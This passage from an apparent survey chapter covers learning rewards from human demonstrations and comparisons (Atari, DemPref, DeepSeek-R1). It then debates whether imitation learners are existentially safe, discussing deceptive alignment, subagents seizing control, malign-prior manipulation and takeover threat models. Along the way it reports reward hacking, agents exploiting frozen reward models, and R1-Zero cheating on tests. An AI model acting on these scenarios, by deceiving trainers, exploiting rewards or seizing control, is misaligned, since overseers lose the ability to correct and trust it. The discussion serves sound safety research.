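Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the combination. They trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each game, roughly 12 to 84 minutes of play. The policy first learned to copy the tester by behavioural cloning. It was then trained with Christiano and colleagues' method, starting with comparisons between clips of the clone's play.

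Imitation continues during reinforcement learning. The demonstrations remain part of the experience the agent learns from, and an extra loss trains it to assign a higher value to the demonstrator's actions than to the alternatives.

The longest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over training at a falling rate. At 750 comparisons an hour, this is about nine hours of work. Other schedules used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In most runs, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons, which made it practical to run many experiments. In some of the others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made them.

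Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups: demonstrations alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both together with extra comparisons generated automatically. To generate these, a program always ranked a clip of the tester above a clip of the newly cloned agent.

Adding comparisons to demonstrations helped in almost every game. The abstract reports seven wins over imitation alone, but the results section reports eight, in every game except Private Eye. The figures probably refer to different amounts of feedback, since the discussion links the seven wins to about 1,000 comparisons. In six games the combination won under every condition, even with the least feedback. In Private Eye, comparisons made performance much worse unless the automatic ones were included.

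Adding demonstrations to comparisons helped most in games where an agent has to explore for a long time before anything good happens. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help without demonstrations. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons beat one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstration data, typically a single round of play, was enough for a significant improvement.

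Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They take relatively little time to provide. Recording one game took the tester as long as an annotator would need to make 150 to 1,050 comparisons.

The agents also scored higher in Pong and Enduro than a perfect copy of the tester would have. Ibarz and colleagues call this superhuman, but the tester was poor at both games and lost at Pong by an average of eight points. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester averaged 33,220 points, agents with demonstrations and both kinds of comparison reached about 3,000. The study therefore shows that comparisons can let an agent outperform a weak demonstrator, but gives no evidence that they can let one outperform a strong demonstrator.

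A weak demonstrator can even hold an agent back. Demonstrations made the agents worse in Enduro, and so did the automatic comparisons in Breakout, where the tester had never tunnelled behind the wall, which is the best strategy. Ibarz and colleagues tried fading out the imitation loss during training. This helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge, so when to stop imitating depends on how good the demonstrations are.

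### When judges try to coach

A person can encourage an agent that is heading the right way before it has scored anything, which might give human annotators an advantage over the program in games that need exploration. People did something like this for Christiano and colleagues' walking robot and Enduro driver. But in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human comparisons beat the program's only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

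Some of the loss in performance came from labelling errors. The annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, and Montezuma's Revenge is sensitive to such errors. But much of the loss came from annotators trying to coach the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, though the game doesn't penalize deaths, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit.

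One explanation is that people judge an agent against what it currently does. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi et al., 2019) describes a method called COACH that makes this assumption, treating feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the table-clearing robot never goes near the dirt, so its owner starts to prefer clips in which the arm moves towards it. Once the arm always does this, she no longer thinks it deserves praise. But a reward model that has learned to reward moving towards the dirt will keep doing so, and if moving away is not penalised, the arm can collect more reward by swinging back and forth than by finishing the job.

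Continued feedback can correct such mistakes, and Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens without it. They took the reward model from a successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although a frozen reward model ought to be easier to learn from than a changing one, no new agent did significantly better than the original. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, finding behaviour that raised the predicted reward but lowered the true score. When comparisons continued throughout training, agents sometimes exploited the reward model, but only temporarily, since the annotator could mark down the new behaviour as soon as it became common.

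This is good evidence for keeping a judge involved, but in most of these runs the judge was a program with access to the true score, so it couldn't be fooled the way the human rater watching through the camera was.

Comparisons also convey the size of a reward badly, because an annotator who sees 10 points against 11 gives the same answer as one who sees 10 against 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agents never learned to come up for air. Ibarz and colleagues say this happened because the penalty for ending the game was too small and because the comparisons didn't convey how much more it was worth to bring divers to the surface than to keep shooting.

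### One model for many kinds of evidence

In the Atari study, demonstrations mainly trained the policy and comparisons trained the reward model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that both be treated as evidence about a single reward. They argue that anything a person does to guide a robot is a choice from a set of options, and that she is more likely to choose options that lead to behaviour she values.

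To use this idea, we have to specify the options she had and what each one means for the robot's behaviour. Let ψ(c) be the behaviour that option c stands for. The probability that she chooses c is then

P(c) = e^(r(ψ(c))/τ) / Σ e^(r(ψ(c′))/τ)

with the sum running over all her options c′. This is the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with τ again setting how random her choices are. With two clips as the options, it becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. It also covers behaviour that nobody would normally call feedback:

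| What the owner does | What she could have done | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task | Any other sequence of movements | Her sequence is probably among the best |
| Prefers one clip | Preferred the other | The chosen clip is probably better |
| Pushes the arm aside | Pushed it further, or somewhere else | A path bent to pass through the new point is better |
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | Stopping here is better than finishing |
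| Gives an instruction | Given a different one | Behaviour that fits the instruction is better on average |
| Writes a reward | Written a different reward | The behaviour it produces in the training setting is good |

The last row is the idea behind inverse reward design. Jeon and colleagues also treat the state of a room as evidence of what people want. If a carpet lies across the shortest route and nobody has walked on it, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose.

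Because every row uses the same formula, a robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose it thinks two goals equally likely. Either its owner wants the dirt in the bin (A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0), or she only wants the table to look clean (A and B are worth 1, and C is worth 0). With τ = 0.5, three pieces of evidence change its belief as follows:

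| Evidence | Probability if she wants the dirt in the bin | Probability if she wants the table to look clean | Belief that she wants the dirt in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| She puts the dirt in the bin | 0.79 | 0.47 | 63% |
| She prefers a clip of the bin to one of the mat | 0.88 | 0.50 | 75% |
| She switches the robot off as it heads for the mat | 0.50 | 0.12 | 93% |

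The owner's use of the off switch is the most informative of the three, because an owner who cared only about appearances would have had little reason to stop a robot that was about to make the table look clean.

A robot can interpret instructions in a similar way. Standing still obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but an owner who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. If the robot considers what else she could have said, it can reject the interpretation that it should just stand still.

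As in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot can infer the wrong reward if it is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. If the owner switched the robot off because the phone rang, she was choosing between quiet and noise, and the robot's 93% confidence is misplaced. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. The multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, which they aren't if the owner was in a bad mood all morning.

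An owner's choice of feedback can also be evidence. If she turns the robot off when she could have nudged its arm, a small correction probably wouldn't have fixed the robot's plan.

### Demonstrate first, then compare

A robot that can ask for different kinds of evidence can choose the kind it expects to learn most from. Jeon and colleagues simulated this and found that demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became better later.

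By a rough calculation, a demonstration of ten arm movements picks out one sequence from 59,049, so it can carry up to 15.8 bits of information, while a choice between two clips carries at most one. But a demonstration also includes the demonstrator's mistakes. A comparison is easier to get right, and the robot can choose clips that test whatever is still uncertain.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, taught a robot arm using a method called DemPref. It describes the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from the goal and height above the table. DemPref first uses demonstrations to estimate which weights are plausible. It then generates pairs of trajectories for a person to compare, choosing pairs that should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

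In simulation, after one demonstration and 10 questions, the method had learned as much as a version without demonstrations learned from 30 questions for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm. In the reaching task, however, three demonstrations gave a worse result than one, apparently because good demonstrations were hard to produce and poor ones led the method to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

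Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. Significantly more people preferred the performance of the robot trained with questions. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. In several cases, the robot trained on demonstrations alone gave so much weight to avoiding the obstacle that it made no attempt to reach the goal in a new layout where the obstacle was closer.

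People didn't find the combined method easier to use, partly because each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate. The study had no group that used comparisons alone, so the evidence that adding one demonstration helps comes from the simulations.

Demonstrations can mislead even when the demonstrator is skilled. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted self-driving cars to drive less aggressively than they did themselves. Even unlimited, perfect recordings of their driving would not reveal this preference, but asking them to compare aggressive and cautious driving might.

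Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed the method further and proved that collecting demonstrations before asking questions maximizes the information gained. The robot can use the demonstrations to choose better questions, while the person would give the same demonstrations before or after being asked. They also made the robot stop asking when another answer would be worth less than the person's time, and avoid questions that people can't answer. Earlier algorithms might ask whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour because the answer would rule out half the possibilities, even though no passenger could tell the difference.

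### From AlphaGo to DeepSeek-R1

Most of the best-known systems learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The first version of AlphaGo learned to predict human moves and then improved by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from responses that people had written, then from a reward model trained on human rankings. Waymo has reported that a policy cloned from human drivers coped well with ordinary traffic, which fills most recordings of human driving, and that reinforcement learning with simple rewards made it more reliable in the difficult situations that the recordings rarely contain.

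DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried leaving demonstrations out of its training pipeline. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspected that human examples might limit a language model, because people often leave out steps such as checking and reconsidering. They therefore applied reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the response had the right format. They didn't use a reward model for reasoning because they had found that models learn to exploit one during long training.

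The result was R1-Zero, the model with the highest cheating rate in Thaman's benchmark. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, because the reward did not measure readability and so training did not encourage the model to preserve it. R1-Zero was also weak at general tasks such as writing.

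DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, from the same pretrained model in four alternating stages:

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Instruction following (IF-Eval) | Preferred by a judge (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
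| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The first stage gave the model a readable style and made it much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but worse at mathematics. The second stage closed most of the gap in mathematics through reinforcement learning, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly reduced performance, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.

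The third stage broadened the training with 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation. The other examples, about 600,000, were the model's own solutions, from which DeepSeek had removed wrong answers and messy text. The fourth stage added learned judgements and produced the biggest rise in the last column. Some of that rise may reflect preferences that language models share, because another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the comparisons for the helpfulness reward model, and AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge.

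In its first stage of training, R1 imitated examples whose reasoning came largely from R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, rather than from people. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people rewrite some of them in a natural style so that readers could follow the reasoning. It then used these to prompt a language model to rewrite more, and had people check the output.

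R1-Zero also started with some imitation. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained much mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to Guo and colleagues, this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

### Written principles as a specification

Some of R1's training data came from written descriptions of how the model should behave. For part of the third stage, DeepSeek prompted a model to follow a few principles as it reasoned. The model had to write short paragraphs in a conversational tone and begin by working out what the user needed, including needs the user hadn't stated. People checked the results, which became demonstrations. For the fourth stage, DeepSeek labelled responses to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe according to safety guidelines, and trained a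 reward model on the labels.

Anthropic had introduced a more systematic version of this in 2022, called constitutional AI, which uses one written list of principles to produce both the demonstrations and the judgements. A model criticizes its own responses according to the principles and rewrites them, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewritten responses. A model then compares pairs of responses according to the same principles, and the developers train a reward model on these comparisons.

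This saves a lot of human labour, and anyone can read the document and object to it, which nobody can do with a hundred thousand comparisons. But it also removes a safeguard, because when one person demonstrates and another judges, the judge may notice the demonstrator's mistakes. If the robot's owner writes "leave the table looking clean", a model working from that sentence could write demonstrations that use the mat and then approve of them. Both stages would contain the same mistake, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

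Someone or something also has to interpret the principles. A rule against hiding dirt clearly forbids sweeping it under a mat, but it is less clear whether the rule covers shutting it in a drawer. In a pipeline like this, a language model makes most of those decisions, using what it learned from earlier text, so the specification consists of both the written principles and the model that interprets them.

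### Why imitation usually comes first

The main reason to fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning is that a reward can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. DeepSeek's method compares answers in groups of 16, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. If the model answers correctly 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of groups contain a right answer. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 5%, that share rises to 56%.

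R1-Zero could skip fine-tuning because pretraining had already taken it past this point. At its starting success rate of 15.6%, 93% of groups of answers would contain a right one if all questions were equally hard. Because difficulty varies, the share would have been lower, but still high enough for learning to begin. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because it played against itself, so one side won even when it was a beginner.

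Agents without such an advantage can get stuck, as the Atari agents did in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training models on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) recommends getting fine-tuning to work first, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero.

Commentators have given stability as a second reason. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek used its first-stage examples to avoid an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek itself says its motive was mainly to improve the product, since users prefer reasoning they can follow. It adds that the friendly first-person style may lead users to trust the reasoning more than they should.

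Training on learned judgements tends to come last because they are the easiest training signal to exploit. DeepSeek used its preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage, after finding that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues that this order also protects the model's reasoning, which is fragile at first and needs to be well established before less reliable rewards are added.

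Starting with imitation is a disadvantage if the demonstrations steer the model away from something better. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, against 78.8% for the finished R1, and was slightly ahead on difficult science questions, but R1 was well ahead on programming benchmarks. These results are compatible with DeepSeek's suspicion that human-style examples restrict exploration, but the two models' training differed in too many other ways for them to confirm it.

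Developers can start one method before finishing another. In the research Jiang and colleagues surveyed, such hybrids became more common between 2023 and 2025. Some switch between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning depending on how well the model is doing. One uses fine-tuning only for the hardest questions, where the model's own attempts would receive no reward. Others give the model the beginning of an expert's solution and let it write the rest. In the example of the ten arm movements, the owner would guide the arm through the first seven and leave the last three to the robot. A robot choosing at random would then succeed once in 27 attempts instead of once in 59,049, and the owner could guide it through fewer movements as it improved.

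## Would a very capable imitator of humans be safe?

Most developers treat imitation as a starting point and then use reinforcement learning to make their models more capable. Somebody worried about human extinction might prefer to stop at imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a highly advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction.

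No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had it would let everyone die. An imitator that took control and then caused extinction would therefore be easy to tell from a real person. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it shouldn't do this. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise has to defend every step of the prediction carefully.

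They take the opposite view of reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. Training makes these agents as competent as possible instead of as humanlike as possible, and a competent enough agent could gain by seizing control of its own reward.

### Why the errors would have to line up

No imitator is perfect, but random errors are unlikely to add up to a takeover. Suppose taking over the world requires 20 steps that no ordinary person would take, and the imitator has a 1% chance of taking each one by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that it takes all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. An imitator becomes dangerous only if something makes its errors consistently favor such steps.

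The training loss might not reveal such a pattern. If an imitator assigns 1% probability to something the demonstrator never does, its loss on her actual behaviour rises by only 0.01. If it would misbehave only in situations missing from the recordings, the loss doesn't rise at all.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator could cause extinction. Most describe how the imitator's errors could all push in the same direction, usually because part of the network takes control of the imitator for its own purpose.

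### Would people take over if they could?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with the conclusion of Cohen and Hutter's paper but not its reasoning. The critic argued that no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to. We have no data on what people would do if they suddenly could, so a faithful imitation might include a willingness to try. The critic expects imitators to be safe because they won't have godlike powers, but any weak system is safe for that reason.

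A defender of the argument replied that most people lose interest in power long before they have that much of it. For example, someone given $10 million will probably invest it quietly rather than take risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The critic expected that at least 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without others' consent if they could get away with it. Both were fairly confident that most people wouldn't want humanity to die out.

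The objection therefore weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. An imitator might become a tyrant, which would be terrible even if everyone survived.

It may also matter what a very small minority of people would do. If one person in a million would let humanity die, a perfect imitator of a randomly chosen person would do the same one time in a million, and so would about ten of ten million copies. The other copies might stop them, as people restrain one another now. But existing as ten million fast copies would be unusual for anyone, and a commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that neither people nor imitations of them would be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

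### Does good prediction need a goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think, which information to acquire and how to improve its own code. Cohen and Hutter apply this reasoning to imitators. Predicting a person well may require choices about where to direct attention. If a part of the network, which they call the subagent, makes these choices to predict accurately, it might realize that it could predict better if it controlled humanity and all available resources.

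Cohen and Hutter reply that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that the subagent would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. They compare two models it might have of its own choices. In the simpler model, a choice changes only the calculation that produces the prediction. In the more complicated one, it also changes the state of a computer on Earth, and through that computer the rest of the world. Both fit the subagent's past experience, because engineers design computers so that a calculation affects nothing outside until it produces its output.

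The subagent should then prefer the simpler model. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit in a model's description halves its initial probability. If the complicated model needs 50 extra bits, it starts out about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Past observations don't change this ratio, since both models explain them equally well.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the complicated model needs an extra piece even if any imitator of humans already has to understand Earth, including its computers. A planner must also work out what would happen if it took actions it isn't going to take. A complete description of Earth contains only the subagent's actual choices, so the model also needs a rule for inserting hypothetical ones.

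This reply works well for an imitator trained on a fixed set of recordings, because its predictions never affected the recordings. It's weaker for a model that continues training after release. People react to what the model writes, and some of their reactions end up in the next batch of training data, so the model could lower its training loss by learning how its outputs change the world.

Quintin Pope gives a simpler answer in his objections to Yudkowsky, which is that these systems predict without wanting to. Similarly, people don't make seeing well a long-term priority, although their eyes and brains are good at it.

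In a related point about imitators, Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself contain the ability to work out how to reach goals. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, the part of the system with this ability then finds that controlling humans is the best way to reach its goal, and takes control of them.

They reply that this confuses making a plan with carrying it out. Suppose an imitator has to predict the emails of someone who wants to manufacture computers. Part of the network may work out which emails would get the computers made, but its results are only numbers in memory, and nothing happens until something sends the emails. They add that humans plan well but a bit lazily, so simulating a planner that would use every resource in the universe wouldn't help predict a person.

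This answer to Yudkowsky's argument succeeds, even though developers connect language models to email accounts and some of the plans are therefore carried out. A pure imitator sends the emails it predicts the person would send, so an internal planner becomes dangerous only if something else makes those predictions wrong.

### Copying a planner without its limits

The predictions might be systematically wrong if the imitator learned a distorted version of human planning. David Krueger raised this possibility in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). A flexible network that favours simple explanations should learn something close to the process behind human decisions, which includes planning, but it probably won't learn that process exactly. A person might plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, and the network might learn to plan without these limits.

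Krueger was unsure how much this matters and suggested several reasons it might not. For example, small mistakes in imitation could be harmless, and developers could choose networks that are unlikely to learn planning.

Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version of the worry, that an imitator will learn to do a task as well as possible because that is simpler to describe than doing it as a human would. They point out that the imitator is trained to fit all the recordings, most of which show ordinary human behavior. A rule for acting like a human most of the time and optimally in a few special situations is more complicated than a rule for always acting like a human. And if acting optimally means taking over the world to ensure success, no human has ever done that, even in work as painstaking as making ever smaller computer chips.

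How far this helps depends on what the recordings include. Suppose the table-clearing demonstrator never plans more than a week ahead. In one recording out of a thousand, she has a chance to rearrange the kitchen, which would keep the table cleaner from next month onwards, but she doesn't. A clone that plans without limit might give her actual choice a probability of 1%. Its loss on that recording would be 4.6, but this adds only 0.005 to the average, so training might take a long time to correct the mistake. If she never has such a chance in any recording, training can't correct it at all. The clone would then resemble the game-playing agent that learned to run to the end of the level because the coin had always been there.

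A commenter on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* proposed a stricter way to train the imitator, using a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish its actions from the human's. If the human would never take over the laboratory by force, even a fairly simple discriminator should detect an imitator that did. The commenter accepted that subtler ways of taking control would be harder to detect. Krueger replied that he didn't think an ideal discriminator was realistic, and that he was concerned with the systems people might build in the coming decades.

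Cohen and Hutter's reply convincingly rebuts the idea that imitation would produce a perfect optimizer. It is less convincing against the possibility that a clone would plan somewhat further ahead than its demonstrator, but that mistake is much less likely to end in catastrophe.

### Could an imitator wait for its chance?

A network might also imitate people perfectly in training as a means to some other goal. In 2019 Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described a scenario they call deceptive alignment, in which a network comes to contain a subagent with its own goal. The subagent understands that training will change it if it performs badly, so it performs well until training ends and then pursues its goal. If this happened in an imitator, tests on held-back recordings would not detect it.

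Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples of deceptive alignment involve reinforcement learning, and that Hubinger and colleagues claim only that it could happen. They give two reasons to doubt that it would happen in an imitator.

First, the subagent would have to believe that it is part of a program running on Earth, that training may change it, and that its choices after training will affect the world. An imitator's training doesn't require these beliefs, because a subagent is useful only for helping with the current prediction, and it could treat the world as ending when that calculation ends.

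This is less reassuring for language models than for robots, because a language model has to know that developers train networks and then release them in order to predict text about machine learning. But accurate prediction only requires the model to know this, not to make plans based on it.

The second reason, according to Cohen and Hutter, is that training should remove the subagent. A deceptive network needs one part that works out what a human would do and another, the subagent, that decides whether to go along with it. During training, the subagent always decides to go along. A constant "yes" would do the same job, so training should replace the subagent with that or find a better use for that part of the network.

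They compare this to a network that learned to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings. If its developers then train it only on pictures, its ability to identify artists will fade as the weights change.

But the pressure to remove the subagent could be very weak. Suppose it goes along with the human's action with probability 0.999 in training. Replacing it with a constant "yes" would reduce the loss by only about 0.001, and the gain shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Whether the subagent disappears would therefore depend mostly on side effects, such as whether the subagent's weights are needed for something else. Raising the probability in training situations also doesn't determine what the subagent would do in other situations.

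Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's design, particularly whether the two parts share weights. Their replies make deceptive alignment look unlikely in a pure imitator but don't rule it out.

### Mistaking who produced the data

An imitator could also go wrong by misidentifying the source of its data. One version of this worry is based on Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). The powerful AI in the story isn't a pure imitator, because it emerges from an automated search for better learning methods. Cohen and Hutter consider a pure imitator trained on human text, which might come to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. Such stories often end with the AI taking over, so the model would continue accordingly.

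They reply that a model has no reason to make this mistake unless somebody deliberately sets it up, since humans did write the text. And even if a model wrote such a story, the author it was imitating wouldn't know how to take over the world. If you wrote a story about a superintelligence in a document connected to the internet, your character couldn't take over the world either, because you would be choosing its actions and you don't know which ones would work.

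The point about the author's knowledge is sound if the imitator is no more capable than the authors it copies. The claim that the mistake wouldn't arise by accident looks weaker, because fine-tuning on insecure code has brought out a villainous character that nobody asked for. Even a villain with ordinary human skills could do serious harm with access to a bank account. If developers then used reinforcement learning to make the model better at hacking, the character would also have skills that the imitated authors lacked.

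Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a much stranger mistake in 2016. He considered an idealized predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data, giving more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, named after the rule for weighting the programs, explains that beings in a universe with simple physics could work out that their behaviour affects such predictors. They might then try to influence the predictor's world.

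To do so, they would broadcast data that matched what the predictor had already observed, so that it gave their program significant weight. At a critical moment, they would broadcast something false. For instance, if people were using the predictor to decide which program to write and run next, the false data could lead them to run an AI that served the beings' interests. Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be feeding him false experiences.

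They reply that the beings would have to choose which world's data to broadcast from a range of important worlds. A program that chose directly from the same range would produce the same data without simulating any beings, and they think it would be shorter than one that simulates them. Both programs also have to specify where in that world the data comes from, so this requirement doesn't give the program with the beings an advantage in length.

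The program with the beings gets about a millionth of the weight if it is 20 bits longer than the direct one, and nearly all of it if it is 20 bits shorter. The predictor can't learn from experience which program is right, because the two make the same predictions until the beings choose to deceive it.

Nobody can calculate these lengths, and the debate has continued. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* moves somewhat towards Christiano's position, away from its author's earlier view that we should take such beings seriously if an ideal predictor does. The main question in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* is whether the beings could understand the predictor with less computing power than it takes to run it. One participant in that discussion argues that such gaps are common, because a problem usually has both fast and slow solutions.

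The ideal predictor can't run in our universe, as a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out, and Christiano's argument may not apply to approximations of it. Another commenter replies that limiting the length and running time of programs would keep most of the predictor's important properties. But neural networks don't search through all short programs, and simulating a universe takes vastly more computation than predicting somebody's next email. Christiano thinks only that the argument might apply to the advanced systems people will build. The argument gives little reason to fear the imitators that developers know how to train.

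### What the argument takes for granted

Cohen and Hutter's main argument assumes that an imitator stays close to human behaviour in situations unlike its training data. Any real chance to take over the world would be such a situation. When the clone that fell off the kart track met unfamiliar situations, it drove badly rather than driving skilfully to the wrong place, and an incompetent imitator is unlikely to take over the world. The assumption is most doubtful for an imitator that keeps its skills in new situations but stops behaving like the people it learned them from.

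The argument also assumes that the imitator copies humans, but DeepSeek's R1 learned partly from the solutions of another model, R1-Zero. Even pretraining text now includes some writing by other models. If a model cheats on tests, an accurate imitator of it will cheat too.

Finally, developers must not later train the imitator on the results of its actions. That can reward behaviour that no human demonstrated, so we could no longer infer much about what it might do from the fact that no human has caused extinction.

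### Is less reinforcement learning safer at the same capability?

Developers who won't give up reinforcement learning could still use less of it. Alignment researchers have debated in online forums whether a system trained with less reinforcement learning would be safer than an equally capable one trained with more.

One side argues that an imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas reinforcement learning encourages any method that earns reward. Suppose one simulated robot learns to walk from many examples of walking, and another gets a reward only for reaching a distant point. The first will probably walk much like the examples, while the second might exploit an error in the simulated physics to launch itself across the map.

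Critics of this view reply that reinforcement learning covers so many methods that the amount used doesn't indicate much about the risk. For example, a developer can choose rewards that produce exactly the same updates as supervised fine-tuning. The critics worry most about rewards for distant outcomes, which can teach strategies that people don't understand. They expect roughly the same risk as from imitation if an overseer judges each action without waiting for its results, as in MONA.

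A defender of imitation largely accepted this, but had a reservation about how the overseer judges an action. If she first discusses the action with a large group of people or AI assistants, it affects that discussion before she judges it. An agent could learn to choose actions that manipulate the discussion, even if it never looked further ahead.

Without reinforcement learning, developers might need a much larger and more knowledgeable imitator to do the same useful work. Critics think much of a model's danger comes from its intelligence, so the larger imitator might be no safer. The defender of imitation thinks changing the training objective is more likely to cause problems than making an imitator bigger.

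There is little evidence to settle this question. Thaman's comparison of cheating by R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 did not match the two models for capability. A test of the claims in the forum debate would have to compare equally capable models and look for behaviour worse than cheating on a benchmark.

A rule against reinforcement learning would also be difficult to enforce, because other methods can bring back the same pressure. Suppose a robot that perfectly clones the table-clearing demonstrator sweeps the dirt under the mat 1% of the time. It makes ten attempts, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward after subtracting effort. The developer repeats this many times, then fine-tunes the robot on the kept attempts. Sweeping dirt under the mat earns the most, so the program keeps such an attempt whenever the ten include one.

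| Rounds of filtering and fine-tuning | Probability of using the mat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% |

Every update in this process is supervised learning on the robot's own behaviour, yet after three rounds the robot almost always hides the dirt. A developer could also leave the clone unchanged and have a planning program search for actions that a reward model scores highly. To prevent all of this, regulators would have to monitor how people use AI systems as well as how they train them. Critics of a ban say a limit on model size would be easier to enforce.

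Cohen and Hutter nevertheless want regulators to treat imitation learners differently from competent long-term planning agents. They would restrict the spread of the planning agents, and they don't want heavy rules on imitation learners to delay this. Supporters of restrictions point out that countries have kept the number of nuclear powers small, and that governments could use large numbers of imitators to help enforce a ban. Sceptics answer that pure imitation may give up too much capability, and that a single country that ignored the ban might soon outgrow the rest.

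### Which systems does the argument cover?

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about pure imitators, so it doesn't cover the leading AI assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all train their main models with reinforcement learning, often on the results of long tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not pure imitators either, so the attack is not evidence against the argument.

Language models that have only been pretrained come closer to being imitators of humans, especially if people wrote nearly all of their training text. So do models fine-tuned only on responses that people wrote. A model fine-tuned on the output of a reinforcement learner does not count as an imitator of humans, even if it was trained entirely by imitation.

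The argument best fits robots trained to copy human demonstrations and chess networks trained on human games, but these systems are too limited to threaten humanity whatever they learned. A proper test would need a very capable system that only imitated humans, and the leading developers have chosen to train their systems with reinforcement learning as well.

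## Does tying a reinforcement learner to an imitator keep it safe?

A developer who needs more than imitation might still hope to keep most of the safety of imitation. The usual method starts with a policy that imitates people, then trains it to increase a reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the imitator. If people almost never do something terrible, the penalty should strongly discourage the agent from doing it.

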